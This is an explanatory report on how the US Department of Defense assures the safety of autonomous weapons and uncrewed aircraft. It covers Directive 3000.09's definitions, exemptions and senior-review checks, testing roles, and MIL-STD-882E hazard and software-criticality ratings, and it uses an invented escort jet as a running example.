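# How the US Military Assures the Safety of Autonomous Weapons and Aircraft

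## What safety assurance means for autonomous weapons and aircraft

Safety assurance means producing evidence, and an argument from that evidence, that a system's risk of harm is acceptably low for a stated use. Makers of airliners and medical devices do this before their products reach the public. The US Department of Defense ("the department") does it for aircraft that fly without a pilot and for weapons that can select their own targets. Since September 2025, the department has also used "Department of War" as a secondary name under an executive order (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

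Most of the vocabulary comes from two Department of Defense documents. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), called "the weapons directive" below, is binding policy. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original in November 2012, and the department reissued it in January 2023. It covers armed systems and guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but not unarmed aircraft, mines or cyber tools. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives testers nonbinding advice. It recommends applying the directive's testing principles to every autonomous system, armed or not.

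In June 2026 the President gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The deadline passed in early September, but the department appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public rule.

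### An invented escort jet

This section explains its terms using an invented escort jet that has no crew, carries air-to-air missiles and flies beside a crewed fighter to protect it. Conventional code, made of hand-written rules, steers the jet. A learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation, classifies the aircraft that the jet's radar and cameras detect. The fighter's pilot supervises the jet over a radio link that an enemy can jam. In assisted mode, the pilot selects each target and the jet carries out the attack. In defensive mode, the pilot switches the jet on to guard the formation, and its software can then select targets and fire without further approval.

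The closest real aircraft are the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a family of air-to-air drones. Colonel John Cummings, who runs Air Combat Command's division for them, told Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* that one aspiration of the programme is to use autonomy "to reduce the number of humans on the loop".

The Department of Defense's weapons directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A "specific target group" means a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks, not a type of target such as every tank of a given model. So the escort jet is working semi-autonomously if the pilot tells it to attack the four aircraft now approaching from the north, but autonomously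 if the pilot tells it to attack any fighter of a certain model. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it.

### Mishaps and unintended engagements

The department guards against two kinds of harm: mishaps and unintended engagements. A mishap is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment, such as an autonomous escort jet clipping a fighter's wing or losing power and falling on a village. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, for example if the escort jet shot down a friendly tanker aircraft. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

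A mishap usually involves a broken part or a collision, but an unintended engagement can happen when every part works. The tanker could be destroyed even if the engine was sound, the radio link was clear and the missile flew exactly where its guidance sent it. An engineer can find most of the evidence about a crash in the machine and its surroundings. To recognise a wrong strike, the engineer also has to know what people intended, so the evidence must include the orders the pilot received, the display the pilot was reading and the limits the commander set on time and area.

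The remedies also differ. When an aircraft develops a fault, it can often climb away or turn for home, which reduces the risk of a mishap, usually without endangering anyone else. When a fighter jet's software cannot tell a tanker from a bomber, it can hold fire. That removes the danger to a tanker, but if the other aircraft is a bomber, the fighter is left undefended and people may die.

One fault can lead to both harms. If the escort jet's navigation drifts, the jet may stray into civilian airspace, where it could collide with an airliner or misclassify one as a threat. Engineers therefore cannot give the flight software to one team and the weapon to another and assume that two separate safety arguments show the whole jet is safe.

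The definition of an unintended engagement depends on what the weapon's users intended, so it excludes some mistaken strikes. If a commander orders a strike on the wrong building because of bad intelligence, and the weapon hits that building as ordered, the engagement was intended. Safety assurance for the weapon covers differences between what people intended and what the system did. The department assesses a weapon's lawfulness in separate legal reviews, and the chain of command is responsible for judging whether a strike is wise.

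### Failure and acceptable risk

In the glossary of its weapons directive, the Department of Defense defines failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Besides broken parts, the possible causes it lists include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, coding errors, lost communications, cyberattacks, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations.

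If an enemy decoy fools the escort jet's classifier, the department counts that as a failure of the weapon, and testers have to look for it. The department also counts it as a failure if the pilot misreads the display and switches on the defensive mode at the wrong moment. Even a perceived loss of function counts, presumably because a pilot who wrongly believes the jet is malfunctioning will act on that belief.

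Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The department adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

The addition is needed because a programme could otherwise prevent every wrong strike by never letting the escort jet fire. If the jet engages *N* targets over a campaign, and each engagement has a probability *p* of striking the wrong thing, the expected number of wrong strikes is *N* × *p*. Better sensors and software lower *p*. Setting *N* to zero would also bring the expected number to zero, but the jet would then protect nobody.

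Engineering alone cannot settle how readily the jet's software should fire. In a hypothetical example, a permissive setting fires on 950 of every 1,000 hostile aircraft the jet meets and wrongly fires on 5 of every 1,000 friendly or civilian ones. A strict setting fires on 700 and 1, respectively. Moving to the strict setting prevents four wrong shots per 1,000 friendly or civilian aircraft but leaves another 250 of every 1,000 hostile aircraft unopposed. Which setting is acceptable depends on how often the jet meets each kind of aircraft and how bad a wrong shot is compared with losing a fighter. The acceptable setting over open ocean in a major war may differ from the one near a busy airport.

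The directive contains no number for acceptable risk. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. One argument for omitting a number comes from the Department of Defense's guidebook, which cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and warns that fixed metrics in policy go out of date as technology advances. The guidebook notes that the 2012 directive needed only minor changes in 2023, after a decade of rapid progress in AI. But a standard without a number can become looser over time. An official under pressure to field the escort jet can accept a risk they would have rejected a year earlier, and outsiders have no published threshold to check the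 decision against.

### Taking the operator out

Autonomy and artificial intelligence (AI) often appear together, but they are different. In the guidebook's terms, autonomy means delegating a task to a machine, and AI is one means of doing it. A rule-based routine that flies the escort jet home after it loses its radio link is autonomous but uses no machine learning. Software that flags tanks in satellite photographs for a human analyst uses AI but is not autonomous in this sense, because it takes no physical action.

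Testers can measure an AI component's performance on its own, for instance by how often the classifier labels a tanker correctly. They have to judge the autonomous system by its effectiveness in a mission, together with its other hardware and software and the people around it. The guidebook compares this to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test first as a subsystem and then in the air. A classifier that scores very well on stored images may still serve the escort jet badly if its labels arrive a second too late for the pilot to step in.

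Another set of terms describes the human's role in the system's decisions. With a human *in* the loop, the system recommends an action and a person approves or rejects it. With a human *on* the loop, a person monitors the system and intervenes only when something looks wrong. With a human *out* of the loop, the system acts without oversight. One aircraft can pass through all three arrangements in a single flight. If an enemy jams the escort jet's radio link, for example, a pilot who was on the loop is now out of it, although nobody chose to make that change. The guidebook therefore calls for testers to examine these transitions, including cases where the design relies on a human to intervene and no human does.

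A pilot in the cockpit is a safeguard independent of the software. The pilot may notice that the radar picture makes no sense, or remember that airliners use the corridor in the evening, and decline the shot. Without a pilot, others must supply that judgement in advance. A designer must foresee the airliner corridor, a developer must build in a response to it, and a tester must find out whether the response works. The Department of Defense describes this in the guidebook as a shift in responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It calls the transfer of operators' years of training and experience into a design "a massive, complicated endeavor".

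The shift changes who has to prevent the harm but does not release anyone from responsibility for it. Under the weapons directive, the people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon must still do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. A commander may therefore be held responsible for behaviour that an engineer determined years earlier, which is fair only if the testers have described the system's limits honestly.

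Safety is also hard to prove because, although one bad flight is enough to show that a hazard exists, even a long run of clean flights never quite shows that the escort jet has no serious hazards left. The guidebook singles out three development practices that make this harder: repairing safety faults only after they have occurred ("fly-fix-fly"), using commercial or open-source software with little evidence behind its safety functions, and adding safety monitors late in development.

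Crewed aircraft also carry risk. The guidebook acknowledges that the department already loses people and millions of dollars of equipment every year in accidents involving highly trained operators. The escort jet should therefore be compared with a crewed aircraft on the same mission, and either could be safer.

### Is safety the central concern?

Officials and engineers often describe safety as the central concern in autonomous weapons. The department's developmental test office sponsored workshops on autonomous systems in 2015, 2019 and 2022, according to *Autonomous Systems*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. In surveys at the 2022 workshop, respondents identified safety as the most critical challenge.

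That finding is good evidence that specialists regard safety as a very hard problem, but weak evidence about the priorities of the department as a whole, since specialists at a testing workshop do not set budgets or fielding dates. The guidebook is inconsistent about the priority of safety. Its chapter on safety calls safety the first and most important step in accepting a system as trustworthy, but its discussion of trust puts effective performance "first and foremost" and lists safety among the other things a trustworthy system needs.

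Evidence from actual projects is more mixed. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the department applies its guidelines for responsible AI. The auditors surveyed officials on ten projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the department had counted by February 2026, and some were at an early stage. Still, a department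 that put safety first in practice would want its officials to know whether their systems will be monitored. The claim that it puts safety first should be tested at each step of the work against what officials fund, measure and sign.

### Who checks what

Engineers divide the checking into verification, which determines whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which determines whether it does what its users need in realistic conditions. Suppose the specification forbids the escort jet to fire on any aircraft that transmits a friendly identification code. The jet can pass verification by obeying that rule, but it still fails validation if friendly aircraft in combat often have damaged transmitters and the jet shoots at them.

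Testing is similarly divided into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check the design against its requirements. In operational testing, representative users work with the system in realistic conditions so that testers can judge whether it is fit for use. The weapons directive requires both, whichever purchasing route a programme takes. Fielding comes afterwards and means putting a system into operational use, including when a unit takes a prototype to war, as opposed to using it in tests, exercises or experiments.

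Five groups of people do most of the work:

- The programme office manages a system's design, budget and contracts, and has to deliver it.
- Testers in the Army, Navy, Air Force and other services plan the trials and run them.
- The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets policy for operational testing, approves the test plans of major programmes and judges the results independently.
- The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing and the standards for it.
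- The Chief Digital and AI Officer issues guidance on testing AI and monitors its use in autonomous weapons.

Some of these groups are more independent of the programmes they check than others. In August 2025 the department placed the Chief Digital and AI Officer under the under secretary for research and engineering. GAO notes that the officer previously reported to the deputy secretary of defense. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) describes how the services have their own test teams, while the operational test director's office oversees major programmes. Congress created that office in 1983, after rifles jammed in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, and had its director report directly to both the secretary and Congress.

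In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and by that September staffing had recovered only to 45 positions, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That leaves fewer people outside the escort jet programme with the standing to say that the evidence is insufficient.

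### The order of the work

Officials first decide whether the escort jet's defensive mode requires senior review, the approval that certain autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding. Engineers then search for hazards, write safety requirements to address them, and agree with the testers on how much evidence each requirement needs. The testers examine the learned component by itself before testing the whole aircraft, first in simulation and then in live flight.

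Testing can't cover every situation, so designers also build in limits that apply while the jet is flying. The services train the pilots who will supervise it. After fielding, someone has to watch for changes in the software, the enemy or the surroundings that make the earlier evidence out of date. These steps all take time, and in January 2026 the department adopted an AI strategy that prioritizes speed.

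## Deciding which systems need senior approval

The weapons directive sets the same general rules on design, testing and training for every weapon it covers, but requires senior review for only some of them. Officials have to establish whether the directive covers the escort jet, and then whether an exemption lets the jet skip the review.

### What the directive covers

The jet is in scope because it carries missiles. The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat, whether or not their force is lethal. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions, unexploded ordnance and munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. An unarmed version of the escort jet would therefore be out of scope, even if it ran the same classifier and passed its targets to an armed aircraft.

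Early research needs no senior review either. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense, a trade publication. That phase includes laboratory work and field experiments, and at the time it included the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The review comes just before formal development. For a major programme, formal development starts at "Milestone B", a decision point in the purchasing process. For other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology maturation phase. A service can therefore fly an armed prototype in experiments without senior approval, but it needs approval before sending the same prototype to war, unless the weapon is exempt.

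### The four exemptions

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a covered weapon needs senior review. Officials work through these questions in order, and a single yes takes the weapon out of the review:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or will it work only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Will it defend a crewed platform or an occupied installation against attacks that leave little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers, under an operator's supervision and firing only at materiel (the military's word for equipment)?
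3. Will it defend a remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle or vessel, again under supervision and firing only at materiel?
4. Will it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, as a jammer does when it cuts a drone's radio link?

A weapon counts as supervised if its design lets operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon fails. Operators do not have to approve each shot.

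An exempt weapon still goes through verification, developmental and operational testing, a legal review and the ordinary purchasing process, but it avoids review by senior officials from outside the programme. The service developing the weapon decides whether it is exempt. The service can ask for advice from the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel of officials that the department set up in 2023. It is supposed to document an exemption before formal development and again before fielding, but the directive does not name an outside official who must confirm the decision.

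### Sorting three weapons

Some warships have a gun that tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires at them automatically, while a sailor watches and can stop it. The gun is an autonomous weapon because it picks its own targets, but it needs no senior review because it defends a crewed ship, shoots only at missiles and has seconds to respond. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air-defence systems often have similar automatic modes, and Breaking Defense notes that both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive exempt them. Exempt systems can still be dangerous, as when Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003.

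The gun would need senior review if the Navy removed the sailor's ability to stop it. It would also need review if the crew used it against missile launchers ashore, which would be an attack rather than local defence. Firing at small boats is harder to classify, since a boat is equipment but usually has people in it. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that tanks pose the same problem. The directive takes its definition of materiel from a general military dictionary and does not address people inside the equipment.

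If the escort jet has only its assisted mode, the pilot selects each target, so the jet is semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. But a weapon is not exempt if the department intends it to act autonomously in any mode. Adding the defensive mode therefore brings the whole aircraft back to the flow chart, even if pilots expect to use assisted mode on nearly every flight.

The wording is based on how the department intends to use a weapon, which may involve less autonomy than the machine is capable of. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article, gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril. The drone can recognise and track targets by itself, but an operator has to make the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. A potentially autonomous weapon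 is therefore reportedly working as a semi-autonomous one. The operating manual could likewise determine whether an escort jet is exempt or needs review. Because use can change, the directive requires combatant commanders, who run operations in the field, to get senior approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

The defensive mode is harder to classify. If it fires only at missiles already heading for the crewed fighter, and the pilot can call off the shot, it is much like the ship's gun and is probably exempt. If it also fires at enemy aircraft, officials have to decide whether a crewed aircraft counts as materiel and whether an aircraft that has not yet fired is making an attack. If it keeps firing after an enemy jams the radio link, they also have to decide whether its design provides for supervision. The mode as designed allows both,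 so the cautious answer is that the jet needs senior review.

A programme office in a hurry could argue that the aircraft is exempt from senior review because its missiles protect the escort jet itself, or another uncrewed jet flying beside it. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for crewed platforms, because it does not require the attack to be time-critical or massed, or the defence to be local. "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work," Kallenborn told Breaking Defense, since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be construed as defending the drone. On that reading, the same aircraft with the same software could avoid senior review if the office described its purpose differently.

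### The two approvals

If the jet needs review, three officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-highest officer. It needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing and upkeep, replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The working group supports both decisions. It includes representatives of the department's general counsel, the Chief Digital and AI Officer and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.

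The two officials most responsible for testing, the under secretary for research and engineering and the operational test director, therefore have no vote on fielding. At that stage, both take part only through their representatives on the working group.

The officials must verify seven things each time:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the system, its displays, doctrine and training allow this, and allow lawful and careful use |
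| Limits on engagements | The design keeps engagements within the intended time and area, or else ends them or asks the operator | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety, anti-tamper and cyber protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
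| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can quickly reprogram the system |
| Training | No separate check | Operators and commanders have and use adequate training and doctrine |
| Controls and displays | No separate check | Trained operators can readily understand them, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
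| AI principles | Plans exist for following the department's ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The main difference between the columns is that a programme needs plans before formal development and results before fielding. Before formal development, the escort jet's programme office could present a drawing of the pilot's display and a schedule of trials. Before fielding, it would need evidence from trials in which pilots used the display and still exercised real judgement over the jet's shots. It would also have to show that its engineers could correct bad behaviour quickly, which matters because an enemy will try to fool the jet's classifier with new decoys.

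The list of checks before fielding has no separate items for two of the early checks, limits on time and area and risk to non-targets. The directive's general rules still require tests to give confidence that engagements stay within the intended time and area. Risk to non-targets is covered less directly, through the requirement for lawful and careful use and the legal review. Officials could reasonably ask for direct evidence on both, but the list does not require them to.

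The check on AI principles also remains partly a promise about how the department will use the system, and few people are available to help programmes keep it. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for the division that helps manage education on its responsible AI guidelines, but only three had been filled by February 2026, according to KJZZ's account of the GAO report. Officials told the auditors that better access to this expertise would help them apply the guidelines.

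### Modified weapons and urgent need

Approval applies to a particular weapon and use. A modified version needs a new review, before formal development and again before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. Turning a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one also requires review unless an exemption applies.

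Suppose senior officials approve the escort jet's defensive mode for use over open ocean against two known types of enemy fighter. Using it near a coast with busy airline routes, or adding helicopters to its target list, could require a new review because the operating environment or the targets would have changed. It is less clear whether retraining the classifier on new images would require one, because this alters the algorithm but the directive does not specify how large a difference is "substantial". A programme that updates its software every month could make many small changes, none of them enough to require review, and end up with a very different weapon. Separate rules on re-testing apply to those updates.

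The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the officials who conduct it requests a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. The waiver covers only the senior review and its list of checks, so the department must still test the weapon, train its operators and review its legality. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

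### How much human judgement is appropriate?

The directive requires every covered weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It does not specify how many seconds the escort jet's pilot must have to intervene, how many jets one pilot may supervise or what share of bad shots pilots must catch.

The standard also does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A pilot who checks the airspace for civilian traffic and then switches on the defensive mode could meet the standard without seeing any of the aircraft the jet then attacks.

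In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing the department's practice, which it can change without breaking the directive. The Bloomberg report, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also disclosed unpublished targeting doctrine from April that anticipates a possible need for "completely autonomous systems".

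A rule that a person must approve every shot would be easier to audit, but it would disable the automatic mode of the ship's gun when the crew needs it, because missiles are arriving faster than anyone can approve a response. A person can also approve a shot without properly judging it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm. A pilot who takes two seconds to approve each target the escort jet proposes may exercise less judgement than one who spends ten minutes deciding whether to switch on the defensive mode.

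The Just Security article argues that people routinely conflate terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and that the department should tighten the directive's definitions without rewriting the whole policy. Its best example concerns the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. In the example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected or have begun choosing targets themselves.

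The escort jet could have the same problem. Its pilot selects four approaching aircraft, which then split up and mix with others. If the jet pursues any aircraft that resembles one of the four, it may change from a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one during the mission, even though nobody has changed its mode.

The article shows that the boundaries between the categories are unclear, but it gives no example of the department classifying two similar weapons differently. CSIS makes a broader criticism and wants the department to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The current directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that recommends targets to a human could influence every strike without senior review.

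These labels already affect contracts. In February 2026 the department had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. As of April, the department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier AI model in such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The main defence of flexible language is that weapons differ too much for a single rule. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that the appropriate level of judgement varies between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. That is a good reason not to set one reaction time for both a ship's gun and an escort jet, but a weaker reason to leave "defending", "materiel" and "specific target group" vague, because whether senior officials examine a weapon at all depends on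 those terms. If a programme office can read them broadly enough to claim an exemption, no senior official will judge what is appropriate for that weapon.

### The directive in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, orders the current update to the directive. It requires the new text to fit a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while ensuring that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It does not specify whether senior review is an unnecessary barrier. Some of the department's leaders had treated the 2012 version as a barrier to developing autonomous systems, according to Lawfare, and the 2023 revision was meant to clear up that confusion.

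A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking him to explain by 26 June how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong target so that the host country would restrict US access to its bases or airspace. The proposed *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would write review duties into law.

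The 2023 text is still the latest public version. Military Times cited it on 16 September, about two weeks after the update was due. The department must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, so the committees could learn of a revision before the public does. There is also no public record of a waiver in 2026, although notices to Congress may not be public.

The department has, however, changed some of the rules around the directive. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it calls for legal reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and it bars a service from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Many counter-drone weapons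 are likely to be exempt from senior review because they defend bases and vehicles against uncrewed targets, so the safety and legal reviews that the memorandum shortens are among the main checks left on them.

A planned Autonomous Warfare Command may also require changes to the directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command, with "service-like authorities", on 30 September and that the department aims to have it partly operating by October 2027. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. If the new command develops its own weapons, a revised directive will have to specify whether the command must submit them too.

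### What is known about completed reviews

The public record contains no confirmed case of a weapon passing senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Perhaps no programme had met the conditions for review, or any that had met them had received a waiver. The process may also have been a deterrent. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive and annotated its successor in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), told Breaking Defense that the 2012 text did not make clear whom to contact or how to start a review.

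Since then the department has disclosed less. By January 2023 it was telling campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of unanswered questions about the revised process, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026.

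Secrecy about a particular weapon can be justified, since an enemy could exploit its limits. But the department could publish how many weapons it has reviewed, approved, rejected or exempted without revealing how any of them works. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether senior review stops unsafe weapons or whether most autonomous weapons avoid it through exemptions. Congress will probably be better informed, because a law passed for fiscal year 2025 requires the department to report to the defence committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

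## Finding the hazards and setting safety requirements

A weapon that is exempt from senior review must still be checked for hazards. In its weapons directive, the Department of Defense requires designers to build in safety according to *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012, amended 2023), its general standard for all types of equipment.

The standard defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. The escort jet's programme office first documents how it will manage hazards. Its engineers then look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the pilot's controls and the conditions in which the jet will fly. They rate the risk of each hazard, choose and apply measures to reduce it, and check that the measures work. An official must accept whatever risk remains, and the work continues for as long as the jet is in service. The programme records all this in a hazard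 tracking system, a database that both the contractor and the government can open.

The standard defines a mishap broadly enough to include unintended engagements, so engineers can rate them with the same tables they use for other mishaps.

### Rating each hazard

Engineers rate a hazard by how bad the resulting mishap could be and how likely it is. For severity, meeting any one criterion in a row is enough:

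| Severity | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
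| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no work days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The top severity category, catastrophic, covers a single death, the loss of an airliner with 300 people aboard and the crash of an empty $10 million jet. The severity rating therefore gives a programme no reason to prefer a design that endangers only the jet over one that endangers airliners.

The standard describes probability in words, and an optional appendix gives example figures:

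| Probability | Over the life of one item | Example figure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to occur often | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable (B) | Will occur several times | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to occur at some time | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely, but possible | 1 in a million to under 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that it may never occur | Under 1 in a million |
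| Eliminated (F) | Cannot occur | None |

The "remote" band is much wider than the others, because its upper limit is a thousand times its lower limit. According to slides from a 2005 talk, published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a committee chose the numbers and had too few levels to make each threshold a tenth of the one above it. The one-in-a-million threshold came from munitions work, where it seemed "unapproachable".

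The two ratings together give a risk level:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

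A hazard that could kill someone keeps a risk rating of at least medium unless engineers remove it entirely. Training, warnings and protective equipment, however good, cannot bring a hazard's rating down to "eliminated".

A probability means little without a unit of exposure. The standard lets programmes choose the unit, such as a flight hour, a missile fired or an item's life, provided they document the choice. Suppose a navigation fault gives the escort jet a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal collision in each flight hour. If the programme counts per flight hour, the standard classes the mishap as remote and the risk as serious. If it counts over a life of 3,000 flight hours, the chance is about 3 in 100, and the standard classes the mishap as probable and the risk as high. The jet is equally dangerous either way, but a more senior official has to accept the risk when it is classed as high.

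The standard also ranks the remedies. The best is to remove the hazard through design, and the second best is to change the design so that the mishap is less likely or less severe. The remaining options, in order, are engineered safety features, warning devices, and a last group made up of signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone for a catastrophic or critical hazard, so instructing pilots to watch the jet closely is a weak safeguard against a wrong shot.

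### Who accepts the risk

The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. Under *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the Department of Defense's instruction on engineering, the programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go up to the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. High risks go to the service's acquisition executive, its most senior purchasing official, or to the acquisition executive for the whole department.

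These officials must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard, so test flights may need a separate acceptance from fielding. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's future users must also formally agree, and Military Standard 882E requires that person to be at the same level as the official accepting the risk.

The officials who accept risks all work in the purchasing chain, which is responsible for delivering the jet. The users' representative is outside that chain but may want the jet just as urgently. A written record provides some protection. The Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023), a supplement to its safety rules, requires its Life Cycle Management Center to record accepted high and serious risks in a database that safety staff at higher headquarters can view.

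### Why software gets no failure probability

An engineer can estimate how often a type of fuel pump will fail by running a thousand of them until some break. Software does not wear out, but a coding error in the escort jet produces the same wrong result in every jet that carries the code whenever a particular situation triggers it. The chance of failure therefore depends on how often that situation arises, and an enemy who discovers the error can create that situation on purpose.

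The 2012 standard calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and it rules out using historical data because most software is specific to its application. Instead, engineers rate software by the severity of the possible mishap and the amount of control the software has over dangerous hardware. The two ratings give a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

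| Control category | The software's authority | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything to detect a problem and prevent the mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
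| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies critical information, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
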